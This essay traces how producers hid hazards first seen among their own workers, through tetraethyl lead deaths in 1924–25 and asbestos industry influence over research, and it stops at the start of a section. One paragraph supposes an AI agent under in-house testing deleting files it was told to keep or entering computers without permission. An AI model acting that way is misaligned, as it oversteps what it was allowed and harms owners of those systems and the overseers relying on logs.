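# How producers have hidden hazards first seen among their own staff, and what this implies for AI developers

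## What it means for a producer to hide a harm to its own staff

In October 1924, five men making tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became violently delirious and died within days of one another. Tetraethyl lead was a new additive that kept car engines from knocking. Time magazine reported that only ten of the 45 men on the job had escaped symptoms. Workers had already died making the additive at plants run by Standard's partners, General Motors and DuPont. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, counts seven such deaths that nobody outside the partnership had connected.

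Makers of dangerous products have often found the first evidence of a harm on their own premises, and for a while outsiders did not have it. Some producers warned people, while others kept quiet or spread a false explanation. How and why some producers hid harms matters again now because companies that build AI systems also tend to see dangerous behaviour in-house before anyone else does. The question is whether these companies have the same reasons and opportunity to hide it.

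"In-house harm" means harm or dangerous behaviour that first appears inside the producer's own plant, laboratory or computer systems. A producer can be a firm or a government, since states also run laboratories and weapons plants.

### Why the producer often learns first

Higher doses are a large part of why hazards appear first among workers. The Bayway men handled pure tetraethyl lead, while a motorist bought gasoline with about one part of it in a thousand. *Time* magazine accordingly distinguished the hazard in the plant from the possible hazards to people who handled the finished fuel and to everyone who breathed the exhaust. The same pattern appears in cancer research. *Investigation of occupational and environmental causes of respiratory cancers (ICARE)*, a French study, explains that researchers found many of the established carcinogens in workplaces first because exposures there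 are more intense and easier to identify. *Identifying occupational carcinogens* (Loomis, Guha and colleagues, 2018) counted 47 known occupational carcinogens in 2017, up from 28 in 2004. The count shows how much of what scientists know about human carcinogens came from studying workers. It can't show by itself that workers fall ill before other people do, because an agent was listed only if studies of exposed workers had shown that it causes cancer.

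The employer also holds the records of workers' exposures and medical examinations. OSHA's *Access to Employee Exposure and Medical Records* (1980) gives the fullest account of this, explaining why the US workplace safety regulator made a new rule that let workers see their own files. About 22% of industrial employees, and about 40% of those in manufacturing, worked in plants that regularly measured exposures. About 34% of industrial workers got periodic medical examinations through their employer, usually from an outside doctor or clinic under contract. Few workers saw the results. One DuPont worker with years of acute bronchitis asked for a complete medical file and received a letter saying the records were the company's property. The worker finally obtained them by subpoena in an arbitration case.

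OSHA concluded that refusing workers direct access was "commonplace, if not the universal practice of industry". It based this on testimony, much of it from unions, and on its own experience and some labor board rulings. It had no survey of refusals. Industry witnesses replied that they told employees enough, but insisted on keeping discretion over what to tell them and how.

A company can hold records without knowing what they show, and in several of OSHA's own examples it was workers who noticed the harm. Robert Pontius, who worked at the chemical company Rohm and Haas, knew of 13 fellow workers who had died of lung cancer. He told a physician, who then made the first finding that the chemical bischloromethyl ether causes cancer in people. Men who made the pesticide DBCP learned by talking to each other that many of them could not father children, and a doctor on the case testified that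 without those conversations the problem would still be undiscovered. The phrase "the company knew" is therefore ambiguous, because workers may know something the medical department has missed, or the medical department may have test results that no one on the shop floor has seen.

### Five steps from a harm to public knowledge

Before the public can learn of an in-house harm, somebody has to notice it, record it, investigate it, attribute it to a cause and tell people outside. This list simplifies a model in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002), which follows workplace injuries from the shop floor to the official US statistics and treats each step as a filter that lets only some cases through. The process can stop at any step, and the steps don't always come in this order. For example, workers sometimes guess the cause before anyone has recorded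 the harm.

**Noticing.** In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980) call this step "naming", when a person tells himself that an experience has injured him. Their example is shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. They argue that asbestosis became an acknowledged disease only when such workers began to see their breathing as a problem. Latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the illness it causes, makes noticing much harder, since a worker may have changed jobs or retired by the time he falls ill. Latency is why OSHA made employers keep exposure records for thirty years. An employer can prevent noticing just by not telling staff what they are handling. Workers at one brake-lining plant did not know that the linings contained asbestos. Once they found out, they pressed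 management about ventilation and got the dust under control.

Staff can know about a harm that is never recorded. Azaroff and colleagues describe a study of 98 employees at several industrial facilities. More than 85% had work-related injuries or illnesses, but fewer than 5% had officially reported one. They feared being disciplined or seen as complainers, and some stood to lose a reward for low injury counts. At a plastics plant that OSHA cited in 1997, the human resources manager logged an injury only if it put someone in hospital, cost more than $200 to treat or took three doctor's appointments. In a survey by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, over a third of occupational health practitioners said they had been pressured to undertreat an injured worker so that the injury would not have to be recorded (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2009). Some of that pressure came from workers.

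Case records can sit in separate files for years until someone compares them. In the late 1970s Union Carbide sold a catalyst called NIAX ESN after only the customary tests for short-term toxicity. Workers at a Massachusetts plastics plant that used it developed bladder trouble, tingling legs and impotence, which their own doctors diagnosed as prostate problems and infections. Eleven of them eventually went to a hospital emergency room together and demanded to be treated for an occupational illness. The hospital called David Wegman, a specialist at Harvard. The two groups of cases were linked only because a Baltimore physician with similar patients from another plant happened to call him too.

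**Attributing.** Even a careful doctor can treat an illness without recognizing that the patient's job caused it. Azaroff and colleagues cite a chart review of 14 Massachusetts patients with work-related asthma. The treating physicians had asked only two of them about their jobs and had not recognized that any of the cases were related to work. Most American doctors get little or no training in occupational disease, so ignorance explains much of this failure. But attribution is also the easiest step for a producer to influence, because a producer that can no longer deny an illness can still dispute its cause. At Bayway, a supervisor said that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". He was later reported to have had lead poisoning himself, so he may have believed it.

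A producer can hide a harm by not telling the workers who have it. A steelworkers' union witness told OSHA about bricklayers at Bethlehem Steel who tore out furnace linings containing asbestos. The witness said the company had examined men in this job since 1952, in a dispensary with 16 doctors, and had never found a case of occupational illness. The union then looked at 15 bricklayers who were off sick. Seven had more than thirty years' service, and of these, four had lost all or part of a lung and two had congestive lung disease. The company had told all but one that they had no problem. It had told the other that his lung function had been getting worse for five years and that he should see a doctor.

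If the account is accurate, the company recorded at least one man's decline year after year while he went on working in the dust. The witness thought the company did not admit the damage because doing so would invite a compensation claim. We cannot tell from his testimony whether the company's doctors had linked the man's decline to the dust and kept quiet, or had never made the link.

Disclosing a harm also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. The Bayway deaths made front pages, but refiners resumed adding lead to gasoline after a brief pause, as *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* recounts.

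### What counts as concealment

To an outsider, a producer that has noticed no harm to its staff looks the same as one that has noticed harm and not disclosed it. There are four kinds of conduct to distinguish.

A producer may simply not notice. It may also not look, meaning that it has some reason to suspect a hazard and runs no tests. Union Carbide had not looked very hard at its catalyst before selling it, though by the account of OSHA's own head it behaved responsibly once people fell ill: it commissioned further studies, stopped production and recalled its stocks. Not looking can be negligent, and it can be a calculated choice, since nobody can demand a study that does not exist. It is still different from sitting on a finding. (A firm that knows its workers are dying and declines to find out why does have something to hide, namely the deaths.)

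A producer can withhold or lie about a harm only if it knows about the harm. The U.S. Radium Corporation withheld and then falsified a report on its New Jersey factory, where women painted watch dials with radium paint. The physiologist Cecil Drinker led the Harvard team that studied conditions there. According to the Harvard School of Public Health, the company's head, Arthur Roeder, threatened to sue when he learned that Drinker planned to publish the findings, and Drinker reluctantly agreed not to. The company also lied to the state's labor department by giving it a copy of the report with the findings altered to read "every girl is in perfect condition". The lie came to light only because Drinker's colleague Alice Hamilton heard about the copy through a contact in a consumers' group.

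A producer conceals a harm when it knows of the harm and chooses to withhold or misstate it. A charge of concealment needs proof of both the knowledge and the choice. Evidence of knowledge should be a dated document or testimony showing that a particular person had the information by a particular time. What scientists found out later doesn't count. Evidence of choice should show that people decided to withhold or misstate the information, such as an instruction, a threat, a doctored report, or silence when a law or a direct question called for an answer.

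DuPont's files on PFAS, the long-lasting "forever chemicals" used to make Teflon, are close to a model case of a producer hiding a harm. *The Devil they Knew*, an analysis of internal industry documents, identifies company studies from 1961 to 1994 that found evidence of toxicity and that DuPont neither published nor reported to the Environmental Protection Agency. The files also show who knew and when. In 1961 the company's chief of toxicology, Dorothy Hood, evaluated tests in which Teflon materials enlarged the livers of rats at low doses, and the report advised staff to avoid all skin contact. The "confidential" stamp on the documents is weak evidence that DuPont chose to hide the hazard, because companies stamp many kinds of documents. Much stronger evidence is that executives wanted one memo destroyed. Concealment can still be legal, since the law that required DuPont to report such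 findings dates only from 1976 and the company broke no duty under it by keeping quiet in 1961.

This standard catches producers whose written records later became public. A firm whose managers settled everything by telephone may have hidden just as much but will look less guilty.

Dates also let us divide a long silence into parts. Detection delay is the time from a harmful event until the producer learns of it. Disclosure delay is the time from then until the producer tells those at risk, a regulator or the public. Suppose a man breathes asbestos dust in 1950 and falls ill in 1975. His employer's doctor identifies the disease in 1977, and the employer warns the rest of the workforce in 1987. The latency between exposure and illness is 25 years, the detection delay is two years and the disclosure delay is ten. Only the disclosure delay can be concealment, and the employer may have spent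 some of it honestly checking the finding.

### Who is kept in the dark, and who gets hurt

A producer can be frank with one audience and silent towards another, so disclosure delay can differ for each. The exposed workers have the most urgent need to know, but the case of the Bethlehem bricklayers shows that a company can examine workers for decades and tell them very little. Regulators depend heavily on employers' records. GAO found that OSHA audited the injury records of about 250 worksites a year, out of roughly 130,000 in the high-hazard industries it surveyed, and did not always require its inspectors to interview workers. Customers may have their own staff to protect, as did the plants that used Union Carbide's catalyst. The public usually has no records and is the last to hear.

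"In-house" describes where a harm first appears, but the harm can spread far beyond that place and affect people who are not staff. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a medical review, notes that 3M's researchers had already found PFAS in fish in the 1970s, and that early knowledge of the risk to local drinking water came from a DuPont production plant. Most of the people drinking that water did not work for DuPont.

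An AI agent is a system that carries out many steps of a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. For an AI developer, an in-house harm would likewise be one that occurs among its own staff, when an agent they are testing or using for their work acts against instructions. For instance, the agent might delete files it was told to leave alone or enter a computer it had no permission to enter, which may belong to someone with no connection to the developer. The harm can have almost no latency, since an agent can do the damage in seconds, but detection may still take much longer. The developer holds the logs, much as the employer held the exposure records, and if nobody reads them, even the developer may not know about the harm.

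## Leaded gasoline: plant deaths explained as a factory problem

Leaded gasoline had been on sale for twenty months when the men at Bayway died. The additive that killed them, tetraethyl lead, is an oily liquid compound of lead. Two to four grams in a gallon of gasoline stop an engine from knocking, which is the noise it makes when its fuel burns much too fast. Carmakers wanted to prevent knock because an engine gets more work out of its fuel if the piston compresses the mixture harder before the spark, but ordinary gasoline knocks at that compression. Charles Kettering, General Motors' head of research, told a federal conference that cars were using only about 5% of the energy in their gasoline (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). His assistant Thomas Midgley tried tetraethyl lead in a test engine on December 9, 1921, and the knock stopped.

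Other additives worked too. Two months earlier Midgley had driven a car from Dayton to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline that was 30% alcohol, according to company archives cited in Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (1994). But lead was cheap, and GM expected to make more money from it. On March 2, 1923, just after recovering from a winter of lead poisoning, Midgley wrote to Kettering that he thought they could count on at least 20% of the gasoline sold in the country, at three cents gross a gallon, and should go after the business "as soon as we can without being too hasty". With national sales of about eight billion gallons, that comes to $48 million a year. Kovarik gives $60 million in the 1994 paper, where he rounds the volume up, and $36 million in a 2005 article.

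GM discovered the additive, and DuPont, which owned about a third of GM's stock, made most of it. Standard Oil of New Jersey brought filling stations and a cheaper manufacturing process, and in August 1924 it joined GM in forming the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation. The brand name, "Ethyl", left out the word "lead".

Tetraethyl lead dissolves in fat, so it gets through the skin and into the brain far more easily than the lead in paint. The New York State Department of Labor's *A Word About Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning* (1924) describes the course of the illness. A man stops sleeping, feels sick and restless, and loses weight as his blood pressure drops. In the worst cases he becomes delirious, believes people are persecuting him, tries to smash through windows and dies of exhaustion. These symptoms are so different from those of ordinary lead poisoning that even doctors who knew lead well could miss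 the illness. Workers could miss it too. Some felt a little better in the plant and collapsed again at home, according to the Committee upon the Medical Aspects of Tetraethyl Lead Poisoning's *Progress Report No. VI* (1925), written for the three companies by their own doctors. The doctors attributed this to the slight lift the men got from ethyl chloride, another chemical in the process.

### Three plants and several death counts

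DuPont's plant at Deepwater, New Jersey, started production in August 1923. Irénée du Pont, the company's president, had told his technical director to treat the job "like a war order so far as making speed". Trial runs had poisoned so many men that the plant opened late. Frank Durr, who was 37 and had worked for DuPont since he was twelve, became the first to die on September 21. Workers called the plant the House of the Butterflies because poisoned men snatched at insects that weren't there.

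GM's much smaller plant in Dayton, Ohio, packed the fluid into one-liter bottles. Two men on the packing line died in April 1924, and GM shut the line down. Deaths resumed at Deepwater that summer, when DuPont raised output from about 200 gallons a day to 700. Three more men had died there by late October. The New York Times (1925) reported that the last, a janitor named Sim Jones, absorbed the poison through his old shoes.

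Standard designed, built and started its Bayway plant in less than three months. Workers there had to open the reaction vessel between stages and shovel the steaming leftover lead through a grate. DuPont engineers visited in September 1924 and were "greatly shocked at the manifest danger of the equipment and methods", but Standard dismissed their warnings. This account comes from a legal history that DuPont compiled in 1936, when it had good reason to make Standard look like the reckless partner. The first Bayway worker died on October 25, and four more had died by the end of the month.

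In January 1925 DuPont opened a new unit at Deepwater that used Standard's chemistry in a closed system. DuPont's engineers considered this system far safer, but four more men died in February and March. The medical committee thought DuPont had relied too much on its ventilation. Men without masks were filling sixteen vessels twice a day through openings a foot and a half wide.

The sources give different totals:

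| Source | Bayway | Deepwater | Dayton | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical committee, April 1925 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| New York Times, June 1925 | not counted | 8 | not counted | – |
| Kovarik, 1994 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
| Kovarik, 2005 | 7 | 10 | at least 2 | at least 19 |

DuPont's 1936 history gives 17 deaths in all. Poor records explain some of the differences between the counts. DuPont gave the medical committee no formal statistics, even though the committee was partly its own. Death certificates listed some Deepwater victims as dye workers and attributed one man's death partly to uremia, a result of kidney failure. Secrecy could also inflate the counts. In November 1924 newspapers reported nine deaths at Deepwater, when there had been four. The count of seven for Bayway is harder to explain. The article that gives it also mentions five deaths in one week, so two men may have died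 later, but it doesn't identify them. The best-supported counts are five deaths at Bayway and eight at Deepwater.

Far more men were poisoned than died. The medical committee counted 71 cases at Bayway, while newspapers reported around 40. The committee said that by March 1925 only one survivor was still incapacitated, and that he had almost recovered. This is hard to reconcile with the case of Joseph Leslie, a Bayway chemical operator whose descendants spoke to Kovarik in 2005. Leslie lived in a psychiatric hospital for forty years, until his death in 1964, though most of his relatives believed that he had died in the accident.

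### What the companies kept back

No local paper reported Durr's death. When the New York Times asked why, a local editor said he supposed it was because he couldn't get the story. Rosner and Markowitz's *A 'Gift of God'?* quotes him as saying, "They suppress things about the lead plant at Deepwater." DuPont's publicity chief, C. K. Weston, called it "absurd to say that the du Ponts have suppressed anything". He said the early deaths hadn't been treated as news because nobody was interested in such things until the deaths at Bayway.

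GM's private letters make Weston's explanation harder to accept. James McEvoy, a patent lawyer for GM, was with Kettering in Paris when the news from Bayway arrived. He wrote to Alfred Sloan, GM's president, that neither he nor Kettering could understand how Standard had "allowed this matter to obtain such broad publicity". He added that the situation was just as it had been at Dayton, and that he didn't see why Standard couldn't have handled it the same way. Sloan replied on November 11 that the accident had brought out nothing "that we did not know four or five months ago", when they had met and analyzed the hazard. The letters, which Kovarik found, establish that GM's leaders knew of the danger by the summer of 1924. They also show that at least one GM lawyer regarded publicity as something a company should prevent. They don't show what GM had done to keep Dayton quiet, and the company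 may simply have told nobody.

Standard's first spokesman, its consulting physician W. Gilman Thompson, claimed to know nothing of what had happened and said that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". At a press conference the next day, he said that the poison was some kind of gasoline additive, but that he couldn't tell reporters what it was and Standard couldn't tell local doctors either. New Jersey officials guessed that it was ethylene or ethyl chloride. Yet *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik, 1994) points out that Thompson already chaired the medical committee. Sloan had approved the committee in June 1924 because of the deaths at Dayton and Deepwater, and it had delivered its first full report in August. After reading that report, Irénée du Pont told Sloan he was "not disturbed by the severity of the findings".

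The companies then blamed the dead workers. A supervisor at Bayway had said that the men worked too hard. On October 30 Midgley told reporters that the injuries came from "the heedlessness of workers in failing to follow instructions". To show that the additive was safe, he poured a clear liquid over his hands and held a bottle of it under his nose. Kovarik suspects that the liquid was glycerine, since Midgley had described to fellow chemists what the additive did when it soaked through the skin. Time magazine repeated the suggestion that the men might have grown careless. Midgley later told the New York World that the companies kept discipline by firing any worker who "spills the stuff on himself".

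The companies' own medical committee reported that Standard had crowded all the machinery into one room and kept building while production ran. Several times a "blowout" sent everyone running outside, sometimes for two or three hours. Two of the poisoned men had only walked through the room on their way to other work, and another had only been mending a ventilator in the roof. The committee also said that workers hadn't always used the protective equipment that Standard's medical department recommended, so the charge of carelessness may have had some basis, but carelessness can't explain the poisoning of men who never handled the chemical. The county prosecutor also concluded that many of the workers had not known the danger. Some certainly knew a little, since they called the chemical "loony gas" and held mock funerals for men who volunteered for the better-paid lead work.

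The companies also had a say in what the government could publish. In December 1922 the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, asked DuPont whether leaded exhaust might endanger the public. Midgley answered that the question had received serious thought but "no actual experimental data has been taken". The Public Health Service had no money for a study, so the Bureau of Mines took it on and GM paid for it. One of the bureau's chemists had advised against doing the study because any result would probably get the bureau into trouble with some commercial interest.

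In September 1923 the bureau agreed to give the press no progress reports, because GM feared "scare headlines and false impressions". Bureau staff even avoided the word "lead" in their own letters in case one leaked. In June 1924 GM added a clause that let it see manuscripts before publication for "comment and criticism". Two months later the new Ethyl corporation asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and got it. Rosner and Markowitz call this a veto over United States government research. Although the bureau had agreed to stay silent, a GM research director assured the American Medical Association in July 1924, months before the bureau published anything, that the study would find no danger from exhaust.

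### How it came out within days

The first Bayway death alarmed the county medical examiner, who called the prosecutor. Reporters followed, and the story was on front pages on October 27. The next day Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an expert on poison gas and car exhaust, told the newspapers that the poison was tetraethyl lead. He knew about it because GM had once asked him to study it, and he had refused because the terms gave him too little freedom. The Workers' Health Bureau, a labor group that investigated hazards at work, released a telegram in which Henderson called the additive "one of the most dangerous things in the country today". The same day the *Herald Tribune* found a paper in which Midgley had warned chemists about ten months earlier that tetraethyl lead soaking through the skin caused wild hallucinations.

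Doctors at the Manhattan hospital treating the men contradicted Standard, which blamed a "sudden escape of fumes from large retorts". They told the *Herald Tribune* that lead had gradually built up in the men's bodies, which pointed to everyday conditions in the plant. But Thompson, who was in charge of the patients, kept the ward closed to the press. When reporters asked Midgley on October 30 about other plants, he admitted that two men had died in Dayton and that doctors had put more than fifty others under observation. He said that DuPont had had "similar problems" but didn't mention that he had been poisoned himself.

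Durr's death a year earlier had produced none of this. He was the only one who died then, and the du Ponts owned the daily papers in Wilmington, the nearest city. At Bayway, five men died within a week, just across the harbor from New York, the biggest newspaper market in the world. These differences probably did more to make the deaths public than any difference in how the companies behaved.

### How far it was concealment

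The companies knew about the earlier deaths. Some of DuPont's own workers had died at Deepwater, and a doctor who had worked there told the New York Times that he treated several hundred poisoned men in the first year. According to Sloan's letter, GM knew by the middle of 1924. The evidence that the companies chose to keep quiet is more uneven. The strongest is that Thompson, when reporters asked him directly, denied knowing things that he knew. McEvoy's letter and the editor's complaint suggest a wider policy of avoiding publicity. New Jersey's labor commissioner said that nobody had told him the Bayway men were in danger, and one of his officials blamed the secrecy around the experiments. It is unclear whether the companies had any legal duty to tell the commissioner.

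DuPont took about thirteen months to disclose Durr's death, and GM took about six to disclose the two deaths at Dayton. Both disclosures came on October 30, when Midgley met the press and Irénée du Pont put out a statement. Du Pont admitted that his company had had trouble in "the experimental period", "even to the extent of fatalities", but said that in the past several months "only slight difficulties have been encountered". His statement hid three deaths that The New York Times later counted at Deepwater in those months. Sim Jones had died ten days before the statement. Someone in du Pont's position could hardly have been unaware of all three deaths, though no document shows exactly what he knew that day.

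The companies did not hide that the lead compound was poisonous. Midgley had published a description of its effects, and in January 1923 he declined speaking invitations, explaining that work with organic lead had affected his lungs. The companies also took the danger to workers more seriously than their press statements suggest. Standard's medical department closed the Bayway plant on the day of the first death. DuPont began planning its closed system in April 1924, six months before the Bayway deaths. After the deaths of early 1925, New Jersey kept the Deepwater plant shut for five weeks, and DuPont spent $60,000 on changes, including ventilation that renewed the air every forty seconds. GM stopped shipping the fluid in small cans, which had caused most of the exposure at Dayton, and took men off the work at the first sign of lead in their blood. Cases there became fewer and milder. These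 measures did not inform outsiders of the deaths, but companies indifferent to whether their workers died would not have taken them.

### A hazard for the factory and none for the street

With the deaths on the front pages, the companies could no longer deny that tetraethyl lead killed people, but they could still deny that it endangered their customers. In its October 30 statement, Standard conceded that the concentrated chemical was a poison and that making it had caused "unforeseen accidents". But it said that the gasoline on sale contained only about one part in a thousand, and that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had handled it for over a year without a report of harm. Du Pont drew the same distinction in its statement. The next day, at GM's insistence, the Bureau of Mines released its preliminary findings, in which it called the danger from lead in the streets "seemingly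 remote".

This defense was partly right. The tetraethyl lead in gasoline was diluted a thousandfold, and no motorist was going to die the way the Bayway men had. Henderson had also made the defense easier by getting his first warning wrong. He thought GM meant to put undiluted tetraethyl lead in a second tank in every car, and he had to correct himself a few days later. His revised objection, which was much stronger, was that if every car used leaded gasoline, traffic would drop a ton of lead dust a day on Fifth Avenue, and people breathing it would slowly accumulate lead. The deaths at Bayway could not settle whether he was right, and neither could a year without sudden illness among motorists, since slow poisoning would not have caused any.

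Scientists at Harvard objected that the Bureau of Mines had kept its animal cages well ventilated, so lead dust never built up as it would in a street or garage. The companies' doctors complained that the critics had never visited the laboratory. By April 1925, however, those doctors had found that animals whose skin touched the diluted gasoline every day for a few weeks absorbed lead, and that some showed symptoms of chronic lead poisoning. The companies did not hide these results. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who ran experiments for them, presented his findings in public that May, but he privately told a government colleague that he was "convinced that there is some hazard" and asked him to keep the remark confidential.

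Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, advised the Workers' Health Bureau while he was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. He secretly passed the group's criticisms to the government so that officials could prepare a reply. He also wrote an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* in which he vouched for the "complete safety" of leaded gasoline for the public.

On May 5, 1925, Ethyl stopped distributing the additive. Rosner and Markowitz place the decision at the end of the Surgeon General's conference two weeks later, but the conference's resolution praised it as a step already taken. The company gave up real sales, but it was already under heavy pressure. New York City and several other places had banned the fuel, and production at Deepwater had stopped in April.

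More than a hundred people came to the conference in Washington on May 20. Cumming told them that no federal law let him restrict the product even if it proved harmful. The Interior Secretary, whose department included the Bureau of Mines, admitted that people had treated the bureau's report as conclusive, though it "was not intended to be final." Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau answered that it had been no gift to the men it killed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, thought the danger to the public was more serious. A company might control conditions in a factory, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?"

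Officials nevertheless treated the factory question as settled. Those at the conference generally accepted that making the concentrate was "a distinct industrial hazard", according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), and so they turned to the risk to drivers, garage workers and the public. This suited the companies, because they could manage an admitted hazard in three plants with ventilation, masks and medical checks, but a hazard in the fuel itself would have ended the business. The conference asked for a committee of seven experts to report on retail distribution and general use, if possible by January 1, and insisted that the work be funded only with public money.

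The deadline shaped the study. The investigators did not have time to follow people from their first exposure, so they examined men in Dayton and Cincinnati, where leaded gasoline had been on sale longest. They tested 252 men in five groups:

- 36 drivers who used unleaded gasoline
- 77 drivers who used leaded gasoline
- 21 garage and filling-station workers who handled only unleaded gasoline
- 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled leaded gasoline
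- 61 men from industrial plants with a known lead hazard

The investigators included the last group to check that the tests could detect lead in men still well enough to work. They measured the lead in each man's feces, tested the strength of his wrists and fingers, and looked for "stippled" red blood cells, whose grainy appearance is a sign of absorbed lead. Some of the men exposed to leaded gasoline had stippled cells, but none had outright lead poisoning. About a quarter of them had more than a milligram of lead in their samples, though the industrial workers had much more.

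In January 1926 the committee found "at present no good grounds for prohibiting the use of ethyl gasoline", provided that the states regulated it. It acknowledged that the group it studied was small and the exposure short. It warned that wider use might create very different conditions, and that even the slight storage of lead it had seen might in time cause chronic disease. It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and that Congress should pay for more. All the subjects were grown men, so the study provided no evidence about children. Despite the rule about public money, the committee also relied on a test from Ethyl's laboratory to estimate the lead in the streets. The test suggested that about 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik argues that this was badly wrong, because the test engine had run for only 1,000 hours and could not go on storing lead forever.

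So the committee was not hiding a danger it knew about, and the evidence suggests that the companies weren't either, at least about exhaust. The companies had warnings, a strong reason to look further and a financial interest in not finding much. But their claim that there was no substitute was false, and they had reason to know it. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could do the job, although he had himself published on alcohol and benzene blends. That September, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends were at least as good as leaded gasoline at preventing knock. The companies' claim made the risk to the public look like one the country had to accept.

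Leaded gasoline went back on sale in 1926. In *Ethyl Gas*, a sarcastic article in the communist *Daily Worker*, Sparks (1926) observed that this was good news for car owners but not for the people who worked in garages or made the additive. Congress never paid for the follow-up studies. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, argued that industry should pay for further studies, and for about forty years he and the companies' other scientists did most of the research on the product's safety.

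By the late 1930s nearly 90% of American gasoline contained lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about a thousand times the natural amount of lead. Regulators began to phase lead out of gasoline in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to meet new pollution limits, and the United States banned it for road vehicles in 1996. According to Kovarik, the average blood lead of American children under six fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 after the phase-out.

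## Asbestos: control over research, publication and diagnosis

The five men at Bayway died within days of one another, and newspapers put the story on their front pages almost as quickly. Asbestos makers faced no such sudden publicity, because their workers fell ill ten to forty years after first breathing the dust. During that time, the companies could influence what scientists published and what sick workers were told about their own lungs.

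Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that resist fire and acid but are soft enough to spin into yarn. Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late*, lists fireproofing, insulation and car parts among their uses. The fibers do harm mainly when people breathe them in. *Asbestos and disease* explains that the body breaks them down so poorly that they can stay in the lungs for long periods. The resulting scarring, called asbestosis, makes a person more and more short of breath and can get worse even after exposure ends. Asbestos also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is very rare without exposure. Asbestosis usually takes more than ten years to develop fully, and the cancers tend to appear twenty to forty years after exposure.

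A slow disease is easier to hide than sudden death because men who started work together fall ill in different years, and a family doctor can mistake scarred lungs for tuberculosis or a weak heart. An X-ray can show the scarring before a man has symptoms, so a company that X-rays its workers may know that one of them is ill years before he does.

### What was public by 1935

British factory inspectors wrote about the "evil effects of asbestos dust" in their report for 1898. In 1924 a pathologist named Cooke described a woman of 33 who had died of scarred lungs after working on and off in asbestos plants since she was 13. *Report of Barry I. Castleman*, an expert statement for a recent lawsuit, traces most of this early history. Castleman has advised plaintiffs' lawyers since the 1970s, but anyone can check his list of publications against the journals.

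The most important early study was a British Factory Inspectorate survey of 363 people then working with asbestos. E. R. A. Merewether, a physician, and C. W. Price, an engineer, reported in 1930 that 26% of them had asbestosis. Nobody with less than five years in the industry had it, but 80% of those with twenty years or more did. The true share was probably higher, because the survey missed workers who had already left because they couldn't breathe. Merewether and Price recommended controlling the dust and examining workers regularly. They also thought workers should learn enough to have "a sane appreciation of the risk". A few years later Merewether showed that British victims of asbestosis had died at 41 on average, after 15 years of exposure. Victims of silicosis, the disease that miners get from stone dust, had died at 54 on average, after 40 years of exposure.

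American doctors could read about asbestosis in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which reached most of the country's physicians and ran editorials on the disease in 1928 and 1930. By 1932 there were at least 60 publications on it. That year a doctor from the Bureau of Mines described a man who had developed asbestosis while maintaining pipe insulation in a government hospital, so the risk was already known to extend to people who only used asbestos products. In 1935 Pennsylvania's labor department reported asbestosis in a quarter of the workers it had examined, including some from the least dusty jobs it measured. Life insurers had noticed the danger by 1918, when an insurance actuary reported that American and Canadian companies did not sell policies to asbestos workers.

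American makers therefore couldn't keep it secret that asbestos dust scars the lungs. But few asbestos workers read medical journals, and the companies still controlled access to their plants and X-ray films. They could also pay for new research and set its terms. It was less clear whether asbestos caused cancer, because the first reports of lung cancer in people with asbestosis appeared only in 1935 and covered too few cases to prove it.

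### The Metropolitan Life study

The industry's first large American study came from the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, which insured many asbestos makers against claims by their workers. Anthony Lanza, its assistant medical director, led a team that examined 126 workers chosen at random from five plants and mines, most of them owned by Johns-Manville, the country's largest asbestos manufacturer. The team classed 67 workers as having asbestosis and 39 as doubtful, according to Science for the People's *Asbestos*. The 67 were 53% of the group, twice the British figure, though Castleman notes that all the workers examined had at least three years' exposure.

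*New Data on Asbestos Indicate Cover-Up of Effects on Workers* (Richards, 1978) describes what happened to Lanza's draft, using company files that had just surfaced in lawsuits. In 1934 Lanza gave the draft to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer for Johns-Manville, and George Hobart, another industry lawyer. New Jersey was then deciding whether to let workers claim compensation for asbestosis. Brown wrote that nobody wanted Lanza to "alter by one jot or tittle any scientific facts". He asked only that Lanza include everything favorable and not paint the unfavorable parts "in darker tones than the circumstances justify". Lanza then lowered his estimate of the damage that asbestosis might do. New Jersey did not make the disease compensable for another eleven years.

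The published report kept its main finding, the 53% figure, but the lawyers secured a milder account of the disease's severity while state officials were deciding whether to compensate workers for it. No document shows that the milder wording caused New Jersey's delay. Sponsors often comment on drafts, and General Motors had obtained the same privilege from the Bureau of Mines ten years earlier. But Brown and Hobart were lawyers with claims to defend, and readers of the report had no way of knowing that they had helped shape it.

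Companies could also affect who was left for a survey to examine. When the Public Health Service studied asbestos textile plants in North Carolina in the late 1930s, the plants had discharged workers before the investigators got in. The investigators tried to allow for the missing workers and estimated that 27.5% of the workforce had asbestosis. They recommended a limit of 5 million dust particles per cubic foot of air, but acknowledged that Pennsylvania had found cases of the disease at about that level.

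### "The less said about asbestos"

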